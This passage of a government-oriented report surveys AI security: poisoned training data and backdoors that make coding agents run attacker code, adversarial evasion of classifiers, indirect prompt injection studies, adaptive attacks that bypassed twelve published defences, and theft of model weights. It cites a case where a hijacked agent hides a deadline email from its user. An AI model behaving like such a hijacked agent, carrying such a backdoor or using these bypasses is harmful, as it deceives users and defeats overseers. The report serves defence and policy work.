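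Attackers can also target models after pretraining. *Trained to betray* (Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues, 2026), a Microsoft study, describes how poisoned datasets and poisoned checkpoints (saved copies of a model's weights) can make coding agents run an attacker's code. The attacker has to persuade a developer to fine-tune on the dataset or load the checkpoint, which is harder than posting on the web, but the model then goes through fewer stages of clean training that could remove the poison. Clean training may not remove it anyway. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) cites an earlier Anthropic experiment in which a range of safety training methods failed to remove backdoors.

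### Getting past the filters

The pretraining experiments start with the poison already in the data, but outside an experiment, a planted page must first get past the crawler, the program that collects web pages, and then the developer's filters. Graf and colleagues estimated how often a planted comment would get through. They scanned 181,857 pages from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web that many developers use, and found comments on 3.4 per cent of them. To avoid harming live websites, they replaced real comments with planted ones in saved copies of the pages. They then processed the copies with the tools behind Dolma 3, an openly documented training dataset.

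The step that extracts plain text from a page kept 71.9 per cent of the planted comments. Filters for spam-like pages, for text not in English and for low quality then let through 5.5 per cent of what remained. Multiplying the three figures gives the chance that an attempt on a random page ends up in the training data:

0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055 ≈ 0.0013, or 0.13 per cent

To get 250 poisoned documents into the data, an attacker would have to try about 190,000 pages, which is feasible with automated posting. But this estimate combines two experiments that are not fully comparable, because the 250 documents in the earlier one averaged 1,680 tokens, while the planted comments averaged 37.5 words. The real number of attempts could also be much higher, since many sites may block automated posts in ways that a saved copy of the page does not show. Some developers also have a language model rewrite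 web text before training on it. In tests by Graf and colleagues, this removed the signal from gibberish-style poison but preserved about two thirds of the plain false claims. Planted advertisements all failed, because their text never reached the extracted page.

The same researchers trained models of up to 1.3 billion parameters on text that praised one company over a rival, such as Boeing over Airbus. When 0.1 per cent of the training data was poisoned, the largest model favoured the promoted company 71.5 per cent of the time, against 52.5 per cent for a clean model. After clean post-training, the figures were 54.0 and 51.3 per cent. Larger models lost more of the bias than smaller ones, whereas the backdoor that Hu and colleagues planted was stronger in larger models. Post-training may dilute a slanted opinion because it includes many ordinary questions, but leave a backdoor in place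 because it never includes the trigger. Neither team tested this explanation. If it is right, a government should worry more about rare, deliberate triggers than about a general slant in what models say.

### Medical misinformation

False medical claims planted in training data need no trigger, because any patient who asks about the affected topic may receive one. In *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks*, Alber and colleagues (2025) simulated an attack that replaced 0.001 per cent of the training tokens with medical misinformation. Harmful answers to adversarial prompts rose by 4.8 per cent while scores on standard language tests stayed the same, according to the review *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice*, which also describes the attack as cheap and technically simple. The rise is modest, and patients rarely phrase their questions the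 way a tester would, but a hospital that chose between models on these test scores could not identify the poisoned one.

Alber and colleagues also built a defence that compares a model's answers with a knowledge graph, a database of established relationships such as which drug treats which disease. It caught 91.9 per cent of the harmful material, and 81.3 per cent of what it flagged was harmful. At those rates, for every 1,000 harmful answers, it would miss 81 and wrongly flag about 211 sound ones. In a hospital where harmful answers were rarer than in the test, false alarms would make up a larger share of the flags, and doctors might start to ignore the flags. A knowledge graph also lags behind research, so the defence could flag a correct answer about a new drug.

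*Embracing Large Language Models for Medical Applications, Part II* judges that, for medical tools that look up documents or act as agents, prompt injection at the time of use is often a more pressing threat than poisoning. An attacker who can insert an instruction into a clinical note gets a result the same day, without waiting for a developer to train a new model.

### Propaganda and military strategy

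The Israeli security institute INSS (2026) argues that data poisoning is a strategic vulnerability because it lets propaganda reach people without their ever visiting its source. For example, a chatbot's answer to a question about a war may contain a claim from a website that the user has never visited and might have distrusted on sight.

The usual example is the Pravda network, a large group of websites that republish Russian state media in many languages and attract few human readers. The network publishes so much that researchers suspect chatbots are part of the intended audience. An opinion piece in Breaking Defense (2026) goes further, claiming that the UK AI Security Institute and a research lab at the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, have shown that hostile content is already in the data behind widely used models. The institute's work with Souly and colleagues, however, was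 a laboratory experiment. It shows that planted text can change a model but does not show who, if anyone, is planting such text.

It is also hard to tell whether a chatbot repeats a false claim because of its training or because it just found the claim in a web search. The difference matters to a government because a developer can remove a website from search results within a day, but a claim in the weights may stay there until the developer retrains the model. Since opinions planted in pretraining faded in the tests by Graf and colleagues, live search may well be the larger propaganda risk.

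Bresnick and Probasco (2026) argue in the Lawfare article *The Data Is the Target* that corrupting data could become a military strategy now that armed forces use AI to analyse so much of it, and that this could have profound consequences for civilian uses of data. The US military uses the Maven Smart System for tasks that include targeting decisions in the conflict with Iran, and Russia, China and Israel are adopting comparable systems. An adversary that can mislead such a system about what is at a particular location may not need to destroy the system.

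Lieber Institute's *Data Poisoning as a Covert Weapon* (2025), a post from a centre at the US military academy at West Point, urges the United States to poison adversaries' AI systems through covert action. A later post from the same centre, *Year Ahead 2026*, warns that modern datasets are mixtures that civilian and military bodies share and reuse, so the damage rarely stays within one military system. A false map of bridges planted to misdirect an army could end up in the software that routes ambulances. These arguments about incentives are weaker evidence than a documented operation would be. Matsuoka reviewed public evidence up to August 2026 and found no case in which a dormant implant spread through many agents and then caused coordinated destruction, although experiments and separate incidents have shown the individual steps.

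### Signatures, provenance records and component lists

A digital signature lets a buyer check who released a file and whether anyone has changed it since. The publisher's software computes a hash, a short code that changes if even one character of the file changes, and signs it with a secret key. The buyer computes the hash of the file they received and checks it against the signature with the publisher's public key. Editing ten neurons changes the hash, so a signature would expose a Lazarus-style edit made between the developer and the ministry, as long as the ministry checks it and knows whose signature to expect.

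Signing a model gives no protection against anything that happened before it was signed. If a developer trains on poisoned web pages and signs the result, the ministry gets a poisoned model with a valid signature. Attackers can also gain access to the means of signing. In June 2026, attackers behind a self-spreading program called Miasma hijacked publishing credentials and released malicious versions of 32 software packages from a Red Hat collection, with integrity signatures, according to NSFOCUS's *AI Security Incident Case*. These packages were ordinary software, but the same attack would work on models that an automated system signs. Requiring a second person to approve each release with a separate key would make the attack harder.

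Provenance records trace data back to its source. For the housing-benefit classifier, they would show which office supplied each batch of claims, who labelled the claims, and who later changed a label. An auditor could then notice that one official had changed the labels on 60 claims, all naming the same letting agency. The ministry should prevent anyone who can edit the data from editing the records, because otherwise the official could delete the evidence. Even then, the records would show only that the official made the changes, and someone would still have to find out why.

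Developers cannot keep a complete record of this kind for web text. Most pages don't reliably identify their authors, and a single page may combine a journalist's article with comments from strangers. Developers can at least record each page's address, the date they collected it and the filters they applied. If someone later discovers an attack, these records would help developers find other pages from the same source.

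A component list records the exact versions and hashes of everything that went into an AI system, including the base model, later fine-tuning, datasets and supporting software. The list does not detect poisoned data, but once a government learns that a dataset was poisoned, it can use the list to quickly find out which hospitals, for example, have a model trained on it. The list is only as complete as the supplier's knowledge, and a small contractor that has adapted someone else's model may know very little about its pretraining data. The list also goes out of date. Matsuoka notes that an unchanged model can pick up hidden instructions after release from its stored memory, plug-ins or reference documents, so the list has to cover those as well.

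### Filtering

Filtering tries to remove poisoned data before training. It works best on material that looks odd, such as gibberish or imitation chatbot conversations, but the most effective poison in the experiment by Hu and colleagues was ordinary technical prose that stated the false rule as fact. The prose succeeded on 92.7 per cent of prompts, compared with 3.2 per cent for imitation conversations with the same file-path trigger.

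If the number of poisoned documents matters more than their share, a filter has to be nearly perfect. One that catches 99 per cent of poisoned documents still lets 250 through if the attacker plants 25,000. *Cybersecurity of Large Language Models Across the Deployment Life Cycle* describes manual screening of whole training datasets by experts as impractical and prohibitively expensive, even for medicine alone.

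Filtering by source is more promising than filtering by content. Graf and colleagues suggest separating readers' comments from the main text of a page, giving less weight to pages where anyone can post without logging in, and comparing copies of the same page over time to spot sudden additions. Website owners can help by requiring accounts and limiting how fast people can post. WordPress, a common system for running websites, accounts for 85.2 per cent of the pages on which the researchers found comments, so changing its default settings could have a large effect. However, developers who filter by source would throw away a great deal of honest writing by ordinary people, which is some of the best evidence of how a language is spoken.

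Because no filter is perfect, Hu and colleagues think it is more practical to check an agent's actions before it carries them out. The housing-benefit classifier's training data comes from a few known offices, so controlling who can change the data is much easier than recognising poisoned data afterwards.

### What only a state can provide

Companies can sign models, filter data and publish component lists without government help, but they cannot issue the official version of a country's laws, population statistics, land register or list of approved medicines. A government can sign these records when it publishes them and keep dated copies, some offline, where the people who maintain the live version cannot alter them. Officials can then detect tampering by comparing the live version with the copies. Developers could train models on the signed copies, and hospitals could check a model's answers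 against the list of approved medicines.

Trusted copies have weaknesses too. A copy preserves any mistake or forgery in the original, so an entry falsified three years ago will be in every backup made since. Copies also go out of date as laws and medical advice change. They cover only what the state records, and most questions people ask a chatbot have no official answer. A government that tried to supply official answers to political questions would be feeding its own propaganda to models.

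Small languages deserve particular attention because, as Graf and colleagues warn, an attacker could more easily saturate the web in a language with little text. This probably matters more for false claims than for backdoors, since honest text can contradict a false claim but is unlikely to contain a backdoor's secret trigger. Few companies will pay to build a clean collection of text in a language with a million speakers. The state could assemble one from its national library, parliamentary records and public broadcaster, and record the source of every document. It would need to get the rights from authors and publishers, and leave out personal records that a model might later reveal.

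Unlike a company, a state can also legally require a supplier to hand over private records, and its intelligence agencies may learn of a foreign poisoning campaign before any developer does. Their warning is useful only if they pass it on quickly, with enough detail for developers to find the poisoned pages. A government that poisons other countries' data has a reason not to give its own hospitals a precise warning, because doing so could expose its operation.

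## Protecting systems in use from manipulated inputs

Even a model trained on clean data and delivered without tampering has to accept inputs from strangers. A car's camera captures whatever is at the roadside, and the ministry's language model processes whatever claimants upload.

### How a small change crosses a boundary

A classifier divides all possible inputs into regions, one for each answer, and researchers call the border between two regions a decision boundary. Evasion pushes an input across that boundary with a change of limited size. If f(x) is the model's answer to input x, and δ is the attacker's change, the attack succeeds when

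f(x + δ) ≠ f(x), with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε

where ‖δ‖ is the size of the change and ε is the limit. In a targeted attack, the attacker also picks the wrong answer in advance. Size can mean the largest change to any single value, or the ordinary straight-line distance between the two inputs, extended to many dimensions. The limit stands in for a condition that is harder to write down, which is that a person looking at the altered input would still give the original answer.

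A very simple classifier shows why tiny changes can be enough. It multiplies each input value by a weight, adds up the results, and answers "stop sign" if the total score is above zero. A colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels has three values per pixel, or 150,528 in all, each between 0 and 1. Suppose the weights have an average magnitude of 0.01. The attacker changes every value by 1/255, the smallest step in an ordinary image file (one grey level), going up where the weight is positive and down where it is negative. Every change then pushes the score in the same direction:

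150,528 × 0.01 × 1/255 ≈ 5.9

A change to the picture that nobody would notice can shift the classifier's score by 5.9. If the classifier turns its score into a probability with the usual logistic formula, that shift can raise its estimate that the picture shows a stop sign from 5 per cent to 95 per cent.

Random noise of the same strength barely changes the score, because the effects of the individual changes mostly cancel out. If every weight has a magnitude of exactly 0.01, random changes of one grey level typically shift the score by 0.01 × √150,528 ÷ 255, or about 0.015, which is nearly 400 times less than the shift from deliberately chosen changes. A model can therefore handle grainy photographs well and still fail on images with noise chosen by an attacker.

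Modern image models are nonlinear, but they respond to very small changes roughly as a linear model would. Instead of the weights, the attacker uses the gradient, which measures how fast the score changes as each input value changes. The housing-benefit classifier is less exposed to this kind of attack because a form has only a few dozen boxes, too few for tiny changes to add up to much. The gang has to make larger changes, such as a different landlord or a lower income, and the result must still be a claim worth filing. Vassilev and colleagues note that methods designed for images often produce impossible inputs in settings with such constraints.

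### Attacking a model from outside

An attacker with full knowledge of the model can calculate the gradient. An attacker who can only send queries has to estimate it from the answers, which is easier if the service also returns a confidence score. Recent methods typically need fewer than 1,000 queries, according to Vassilev and colleagues. An operator can make the estimate harder by withholding the score and limiting queries. A thousand near-identical photographs from one account are easy to spot, but an attacker can make them harder to spot by sending each from a different account.

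The attacker can also work with almost no queries to the target. They train or download a substitute model for the same task, develop the attack on it, and then try it on the real system. This often succeeds because models trained for the same task tend to learn similar decision boundaries, and so make similar mistakes. Researchers fooled the security company Proofpoint's email protection this way. Query limits and secrecy are still worth having, since they cost little, but an operator should assume that a patient attacker can get around both.

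### Tests on roads, faces and scans

In 2018, researchers made a research classifier misread road signs by putting black and white stickers on them. They had full knowledge of the model, and for years it was unclear whether such attacks would work on commercial cars.

*T2I-Based Physical-World Appearance Attack against Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Driving* (2025) tested the sign recognition in vehicles from two leading brands. Each vehicle passed an adversarial sign ten times per scenario, with the sign either in front of the vehicle or off to the side. The vehicle showed the false reading, a 5 km/h limit or a "children crossing" warning, on 97 per cent of passes. Because these systems can store signs they have already detected, the vehicle was moved away and its memory cleared after each pass to keep one success from producing the next.

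The figure is impressive but rests on few passes, all on a sunny afternoon. Even ten successes out of ten would be compatible with a true rate of about 74 per cent. The researchers also counted what the dashboard displayed, not what the car did. A driver who sees a 5 km/h limit on a motorway will probably ignore it, but a car that automatically follows the displayed limit might brake hard in front of a lorry.

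Other road-sign studies are further from real driving. *The Outline of Deception* (2025) describes tests from several distances and angles, but with research models and signs printed on A4 paper, much smaller than real ones. *Targeted Physical Evasion Attacks in the Near-Infrared Domain* (2025) studies attacks using near-infrared light, which cameras can register but people cannot see. It considers three dangerous outcomes: a car that reads the lowest speed limit and brakes, one that reads the highest and speeds up, and one that takes a stop sign for a speed limit. A highways agency cannot solve the problem by cleaning its signs, because some attacks do not touch them, such as those with projectors, lasers and shadows listed in *Adversarial Examples in Environment Perception for Automated Driving (Review)* (2025).

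The evidence on medical imaging is weaker. Radanliev, Santos and Maple, in *Threats and vulnerabilities in artificial intelligence and agentic AI models* (2026), warn that subtle changes to an X-ray could make a model overlook a tumour, but their experiments used a general photo classifier and a small network trained on handwritten digits. To attack a hospital's triage model this way, someone would have to alter the file between the scanner and the model. A digital signature added by the scanner would expose the change, unless the attacker controlled the scanner.

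Real attackers often use simple methods that require no mathematics. In a well-known laboratory test, printed spectacle frames fooled face recognition, but the people who attacked ID.me used wigs, masks and videos. Vassilev and colleagues describe a similar result for a commercial detector of phishing pages, which imitate a bank's or company's website to steal passwords. Among 4,600 samples that the detector had marked as uncertain, researchers found 100 adversarial ones, made with simple methods such as cropping, masking and blurring. Some of those changes are far larger than one grey level, so a government that tests its systems only against invisible changes would miss the attacks it is most likely to face.

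### Prompt injection

Prompt injection is the counterpart of evasion for language models, but the attacker's change to the input doesn't have to be small, because often no person checks the input before the model processes it.

*Explaining prompt injection* (Rijo, 2026) describes a language model's input as "one undifferentiated sequence of tokens". The ministry's instruction to summarise a letter arrives in the same sequence as the letter. Developers put markers around each part and train the model to give the ministry's part priority, but the model learns to respect the markers imperfectly, as it learns everything else. Database programmers dealt with a similar problem by sending commands and data separately, so that a customer's name can never run as a command, but today's language models have no such separation inside them.

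The damage a hidden instruction can cause depends on what the model can do. If the model only writes summaries, the instruction can produce a false summary. If it is an agent that can also open other claimants' files and send email, the same instruction might make it email those files to a stranger. Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, considers it especially dangerous to combine access to private data with the power to act.

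*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a public competition in which 464 people made about 272,000 attempts to hijack agents built on 13 leading models. To succeed, an attack had to make the agent do something harmful and, in nearly every scenario, keep the agent's reply from revealing it. In one scenario, a user asks for a list of urgent emails, and a planted email gets the agent to mark a message about a contract deadline as read and leave it out of the list. The user sees a summary that looks normal.

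Attacks succeeded against every model, from 0.5 per cent of attempts on Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5 per cent on Gemini 2.5 Pro. One template, with minor changes of wording, worked in 21 of the 41 scenarios and on nine models. Attacks also transferred between models, but mostly from those that were harder to break to those that were easier. The 44 selected attacks that had beaten Opus 4.5 succeeded 44 to 81 per cent of the time on each of the other models, while none of those that had beaten the open-weight model Qwen3 VL worked on Opus 4.5. An attacker who can break the strongest model can therefore probably break the rest, but practising on a weak model does little to prepare an attacker for a strong one.

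The conditions favoured the attackers, who could see the whole conversation and knew which action they had to cause. A landlord writing to the ministry would know much less. But a ministry may process thousands of letters a day, and at a success rate of 0.5 per cent, about five of every thousand hostile letters would succeed.

Outside competitions, criminals are also developing tools for hijacking agents, reports Underhill (2026) in *Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks*. In July, four research teams broke AI agents in four different ways within ten days, according to Constantin (2026) in *AI agent security*.

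### Twelve defences that failed

Developers have published many defences against prompt injection and jailbreaks, most with excellent test results. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 of these defences and bypassed them all, in most cases more than 90 per cent of the time. The original tests had mostly used fixed lists of old attacks, or automated attacks that took no account of the defence. The team, which included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, adapted its attacks to each defence, tried variations, kept whatever worked best and repeated the process with plenty of computing power.

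Two of the defences relied on the wording of the prompt. One marked which text to trust, and the other repeated the user's request after the untrusted text. Fixed attacks succeeded against these two as little as 1 per cent of the time, but adaptive attacks succeeded more than 95 per cent of the time. Against MetaSecAlign, a model trained to resist injections, the success rate was 2 per cent for fixed attacks and 96 per cent for adaptive ones. Separate filters that screen text did little better, although adaptive attacks succeeded only 71 per cent of the time against one of them, PIGuard. MELON runs the model a second time with a different request to check whether the outside text is causing its actions. It failed 76 per cent of the time against attackers who did not know how it worked and 95 per cent of the time against those who did.

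People were still better at this than the automated search, which succeeded 69 per cent of the time on a selected set of cases, while the human participants together succeeded in every case. Judging a defence by whether any of several hundred people can beat it is a little unfair, since most attackers are neither numerous nor skilled. But attackers share what works, and a state that relies on one defence across all its ministries gives them a good reason to put in the effort.

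### Newer models

Some models have since become much harder to hijack. Anthropic reported in July 2026 that an attacker using a set of 1,130 strong attacks, collected in a later competition, had a 2.0 per cent chance of success within 15 attempts against Claude Opus 5. The chance was 5.5 per cent against the previous version, Opus 4.8, and 16.5 per cent against the best model from any other company. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that attacks in a web browser, where the earlier version had been weak, failed against Opus 5 in all 129 test scenarios. With a sample of that size, attacks could still succeed in about 2.3 per cent of such scenarios.

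Anthropic ran these tests on its own product with a fixed list of 1,130 attacks, and Nasr and colleagues distrust tests that use a fixed list. Anthropic acknowledges this weakness and also uses an automated attacker that learns. This attacker made 200 attempts at each of 40 coding scenarios. Against Opus 5, it succeeded in 0.56 per cent of attempts, but at least once in 13 of the scenarios. Against Opus 4.8, the figures were 7.03 per cent and 23 scenarios. The attacker had learned on earlier models, so one that practised on Opus 5 might do better.

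A buyer should ask for both the share of attempts that succeed and the share of scenarios in which at least one attempt succeeds, because the first can be low while the second is high. For the older Opus 4.5, The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* gives success rates of 4.7 per cent for one attempt, 33.6 per cent for ten and 63 per cent for a hundred. If every attempt had had an independent 4.7 per cent chance, the rate for a hundred would have been more than 99 per cent. Evidently, attacks succeed quickly on some tasks but fail on others however often the attacker tries. An operator who can find out which tasks are vulnerable can take them away from the agent.

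How often attacks succeed also depends on the setting. For Opus 4.8, VentureBeat reports a success rate of 31 per cent in a browser before safeguards engaged, several times the coding figure. Resisting instructions from third parties is also different from refusing malicious requests from the user. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the newer Opus 5.5 reports that it matched or beat Opus 5 on every prompt injection test reported, but refused malicious user requests less often than the other models compared.

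The security writer Bruce Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic's Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection*, takes it as known that nobody can prevent prompt injection in general, but thinks developers are getting much better at blocking it in specific cases. A reader of his blog objected that the impossibility result concerns jailbreaks, and that a differently designed model might separate instructions from data. That may be right, but a ministry can only choose among models that already exist.

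### Training on attacks

Adversarial training is the most direct defence. During training, the program searches for the most damaging small change to each example, then teaches the model the correct answer to the changed version. Formally, it looks for weights w that minimise

average over examples of [ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of loss(w, x + δ, y) ]

where y is the correct label and the loss measures how wrong the model is. The search inside the brackets makes this expensive. If it takes ten steps per example, training needs roughly eleven times as much computing. As with retraining on doctored claims, the model loses some accuracy on honest inputs and resists only the kinds of change it has seen. Training against one grey level of noise does nothing about wigs.

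The variety of attacks used to train a language model's defences appears to matter more than their number. *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* (Zorz, 2026) describes a study in which two automated tools attacked the same small model. One collected 7,132 successful attacks and the other 4,282. The researchers retrained the model on each collection and then attacked both versions in new ways. In the worst case, attackers hijacked the version trained on the larger collection in 19 of 40 tasks, compared with 11 for the other. The pattern held in three of four set-ups. The likely reason is that a tool that finds a working trick keeps rewording it, so thousands of attacks may contain only a few ideas. Forty tasks is a small sample, and the researchers had picked ones they knew to be weak. Still, a ministry can learn little about a model's security from the number of attacks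 its supplier used in training.

Such training can also teach agents to abandon the user's task whenever something looks suspicious. An attacker who only wants to stall benefit claims would then succeed. The same researchers trained agents to ask, before each action, whether it served the user's request. Attackers who rewrote their injections over about 250 tries then succeeded on at most 10 per cent of the weak tasks. The retrained small model completed 64.95 per cent of ordinary tasks, up from 61.86 per cent.

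### Checking inputs

Filters that scan a letter or photograph before it reaches the model are easy to add. They are usually models themselves, so attackers can fool them too, and Vassilev and colleagues cite work showing that detecting adversarial inputs is as hard as building a model that resists them. Nasr and colleagues still consider filters worthwhile because they stop unsophisticated attacks. Anthropic's filter, which inspects outside text before the agent acts on it, cut successful coding attacks on Opus 5 from 0.56 to 0.18 per cent of attempts, and the number of scenarios in which any attack succeeded from 13 to 4.

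False alarms limit how strict a filter can be. Suppose the ministry receives 10,000 letters a day, five of which contain an injection, and its filter catches 90 per cent of injections and wrongly flags 1 per cent of legitimate letters. It will flag about 100 legitimate letters and four or five letters with injections, so about 96 per cent of its alarms will be false. If the ministry rejected every flagged letter, it would turn away about 100 honest claimants a day. Having a caseworker review the flagged letters is fairer and, at five minutes a letter, would take between eight and nine hours of work a day.

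### Limiting what an agent may do

A more reliable approach is to assume that attacks will sometimes succeed and to limit what they can do. Dziemian and colleagues conclude that training alone is not enough, and recommend designs that restrict an agent's powers and keep untrusted text from influencing its choice of actions.

The ministry could restrict the model that reads letters to filling in a fixed form (sender, date, monthly rent), which ordinary software would then process. An instruction hidden in a letter could still make the model enter a false rent, but could not make it send an email or open another file. If the ministry needs an agent that can act, the software around it can allow only a short list of actions and check each one separately. Anthropic offers this in some products, with one check on incoming text and another on outgoing actions, so that an attack has to get past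 both.

Two checks that each miss 10 per cent of attacks would together miss only 1 per cent if their failures were unrelated. Failures are rarely unrelated, since a well-written false excuse may fool both checks, and Nasr and colleagues still got through several filters combined. Blocking the agent's access to the payment system doesn't depend on recognising an attack, so no choice of words will get round it. But it makes the agent less useful, and staff who find the agent too limited may turn to unapproved tools.

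### Asking a person

Human approval of important actions, which operators often promise, is a weaker safeguard than it sounds because the attacks in the competition were designed to leave no sign in the agent's reply. The full record of the agent's actions would reveal them, but Dziemian and colleagues consider these logs too long and complicated for people to check effectively. VentureBeat reports that Simon Willison, who coined the term "prompt injection", doesn't think it's fair to tell ordinary users to watch for suspicious actions.

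Confirmation is more useful when it is rare and specific. A caseworker who has to click "approve" 200 times a day will stop reading the requests, but one who sees three a day, each showing the name, bank account and amount, has a reasonable chance of noticing that the account belongs to a stranger. Ordinary software should take those details directly from the pending payment rather than let the agent write them, because a hijacked agent can describe a fraudulent payment as routine.

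### Randomized smoothing

Unlike the other defences, randomized smoothing comes with a mathematical guarantee. The operator makes many copies of an input, adds different random noise to each, runs the classifier on all of them and takes the most common answer. A small change by an attacker barely affects the result, because the noisy copies of the altered input look much like the noisy copies of the original.

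If the noise follows a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, and the most common answer has probability p greater than one half, no change smaller than R in straight-line distance can alter the answer:

R = σ × Φ⁻¹(p)

Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function, and its value at p = 0.99 is 2.33. With σ = 0.5, R is 0.5 × 2.33, or about 1.16. The guarantee holds even against an attacker who knows everything about the model and has unlimited computing power.

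A distance of 1.16 is very small for a photograph. Spread evenly over 150,528 values, it allows each to change by 1.16 ÷ √150,528 ≈ 0.003, or about three quarters of a grey level. The attack on the simple classifier above changed every value by a full grey level, a distance of 1.52, so it falls just outside the guarantee. A sticker that covers 20 by 20 pixels and changes each of their 1,200 values by 0.5 amounts to a distance of 17.3, about fifteen times the certified radius.

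The noise also makes the classifier less accurate, because a standard deviation of 0.5 is half the distance from black to white and badly degrades the pictures. The operator has to estimate p from samples. To be 99.9 per cent sure that p is at least 0.99, the operator needs 688 noisy copies to all give the same answer. Classifying them one after another at ten milliseconds each takes about seven seconds, which is acceptable for a hospital scan but not for a car approaching a junction.

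The guarantee also covers only the stability of the answer, which can still be wrong. Formal verification, which proves similar guarantees by analysing the network itself, avoids the noise but is too slow for most large models. Smoothing makes sense where an attacker could make tiny digital changes, as with stored scans. It offers almost no protection against altered road signs or masks, and its guarantee is measured in straight-line distance, which has no obvious meaning for text such as a letter.

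### What a state can require of operators

Because no defence makes the model reliable, a state should mainly regulate what happens when the model is wrong. One good rule is to require systems to check the model against a second, independent source of information where one exists. For example, a car could compare the speed limit its camera reads with the limit on a digital map, which stickers and infrared light cannot change. A second, similar camera would add much less, since one altered sign could fool both.

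Suppose the camera reads 99 per cent of signs correctly, the map is correct for 97 per cent, and their errors are unrelated. Both are then correct for about 96 per cent of signs, so even without an attacker they will probably disagree on roughly four signs in every hundred. Roadworks would make disagreements more frequent. If the car always settled them by obeying the lower limit, the false 5 km/h sign would work every time. On a motorway, it is probably better to keep a steady speed and alert the driver, provided that the driver is paying attention.

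The state can require a caseworker to review large benefit payments. If 40,000 claims a year exceed the threshold and each takes 15 minutes, the reviews take 10,000 hours, or about six full-time staff, and cost perhaps €375,000. In the hypothetical ranking of systems, attacks on the classifier cause average losses of €1.5 million a year. Reviews that halved those losses would save €750,000, but if tired staff approved nearly everything and losses fell by only a tenth, the €150,000 saved would not cover the cost. Reviews also delay honest claims, so the ministry would need a deadline after which it pays provisionally, at least when a claimant's rent is due.

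In hospitals, delay alone can harm patients, so requiring a radiologist to approve every decision by the triage model would defeat its purpose. The hospital could instead let the model move scans forward in the queue but never back, and require a radiologist to review every scan within a fixed time. An attacker who hid a stroke from the model could then keep the patient from being moved up the queue, but could not delay the review beyond that limit.

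A state should be more careful about requiring defences that reduce accuracy for everyone. In the same invented ranking, a successful attack on the benefits classifier harms 20,000 people and has a 5 per cent chance of happening each year, so it harms an average of 1,000 people a year. If adversarial training made the classifier wrong about one more claim in every hundred, and each of the 2 million people exposed made one claim a year, it would add 20,000 mistakes a year. Some of those mistakes would be easier to correct than the effects of an attack, but to justify them the ministry would have to believe that attacks were much more likely or more harmful than the ranking assumes.

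## Preventing the theft of models and of the data inside them

Query limits and input filters protect a model much less once attackers have their own copy, because they can practise on it in private. Whether they stole the weights or trained an imitation, the owner loses part of an investment, and the public may suffer later if someone uses the copy to prepare evasion attacks or removes its safety limits. Recovering personal data from a model directly harms the people in the training records, while the owner may lose nothing. If a government ranked these thefts by the size of the company's loss, it would therefore give the theft of personal data the lowest priority.

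### Guarding the weights

Weights are stored in ordinary files, so an owner should start by limiting how many copies exist and who can access them. Some AI developers still keep weights on researchers' own computers, according to *Security*, a talk from the research organisation FAR.AI, although the speaker expects this to become less common. A benefits ministry could keep its classifier on one server that staff can query but not copy from, and require two people to approve any export because the thief may be an employee. In 2024, the US Justice Department indicted a former Google engineer for stealing AI trade secrets and sharing them with two Chinese companies, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026).

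Encryption makes a stolen file useless without the key. But an ordinary computer has to decrypt the weights to run the model, and an intruder can then copy them from its memory. Confidential computing reduces this risk by decrypting the weights only inside a protected area of the hardware, which receives the key only after a check of the software running there. The owner still has to trust the chip's manufacturer, and researchers have repeatedly found flaws in such designs. Homomorphic encryption removes the need for that trust by computing directly on encrypted numbers, but it is far too slow for large models.

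Owners can also limit how much data leaves the building. A model of 1 terabyte is 8 trillion bits, so over a connection of 100 megabits a second, copying it takes

8,000,000,000,000 ÷ 100,000,000 = 80,000 seconds, or about 22 hours.

If the operator caps outgoing traffic at 1 gigabyte a day, the same theft takes 1,000 days, which gives the staff a long time to notice it. A thief could shorten this to 250 days by storing each weight in 4 bits instead of 16, though the stolen model would lose some quality.

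The cap also has to leave room for the model's legitimate answers. An answer of 2,000 tokens is roughly 8 kilobytes, so 1 gigabyte allows about 125,000 answers a day, which is plenty for one ministry. A company that sends out 100 million answers a day needs 800 gigabytes, and a cap that high would hardly slow a thief. Such a company would have to keep the weights behind a second, tighter limit inside its own network. Caps are useless for small models, because a 1-megabyte benefits classifier could be stolen in less than a tenth of a second. They also don't stop someone from carrying the weights out on a disk.

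### RAND's security levels

The usual starting point for deciding how much protection is enough is *Securing AI Model Weights*, which Nevo, Karpur and colleagues wrote for the American research institute RAND in 2024. They identified 38 distinct ways to steal weights and estimated which kinds of attacker could manage each one, as the security company Irregular's *Securing AI Model Weights* summarises. They then defined five security levels by the strongest attacker that a system should be able to withstand:

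| Level | Attacker the system should withstand |
|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs |
| SL2 | Professionals looking for easy targets |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders |
| SL4 | Routine operations by leading state agencies |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable state agencies |

A benefits classifier that only fraud gangs want might need SL3, since gangs bribe officials. SL5 would be absurdly expensive for it.

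The levels have no legal force, but developers have adopted parts of the approach. Google DeepMind's safety framework of February 2025 used RAND's levels to recommend how well to protect models with dangerous abilities. In May 2025, Anthropic limited outgoing traffic for its most capable model at the time, as part of measures aimed mainly at non-state attackers. Protection against the most capable states is still at the proposal stage. The *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, whose first version appeared in 2026, sets out requirements for data centres that could plausibly withstand an attack by one of those states.

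Guarding a model file does not protect the knowledge of how to make the model. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) extends the framework to training methods and design know-how. It lists 44 ways to steal them and defines five security levels for protecting them. An employee can give away some of these secrets in a short conversation, so capping network traffic will not protect them.

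### Copying a simple model exactly

An attacker can sometimes calculate a model's weights without ever reaching the file. Suppose the benefits classifier is a logistic regression, one of the simplest kinds of model, and returns a probability p that a claim is fraudulent. For a form with d boxes, x₁ to x_d, the model calculates

ln(p ÷ (1 − p)) = b + w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w_d x_d

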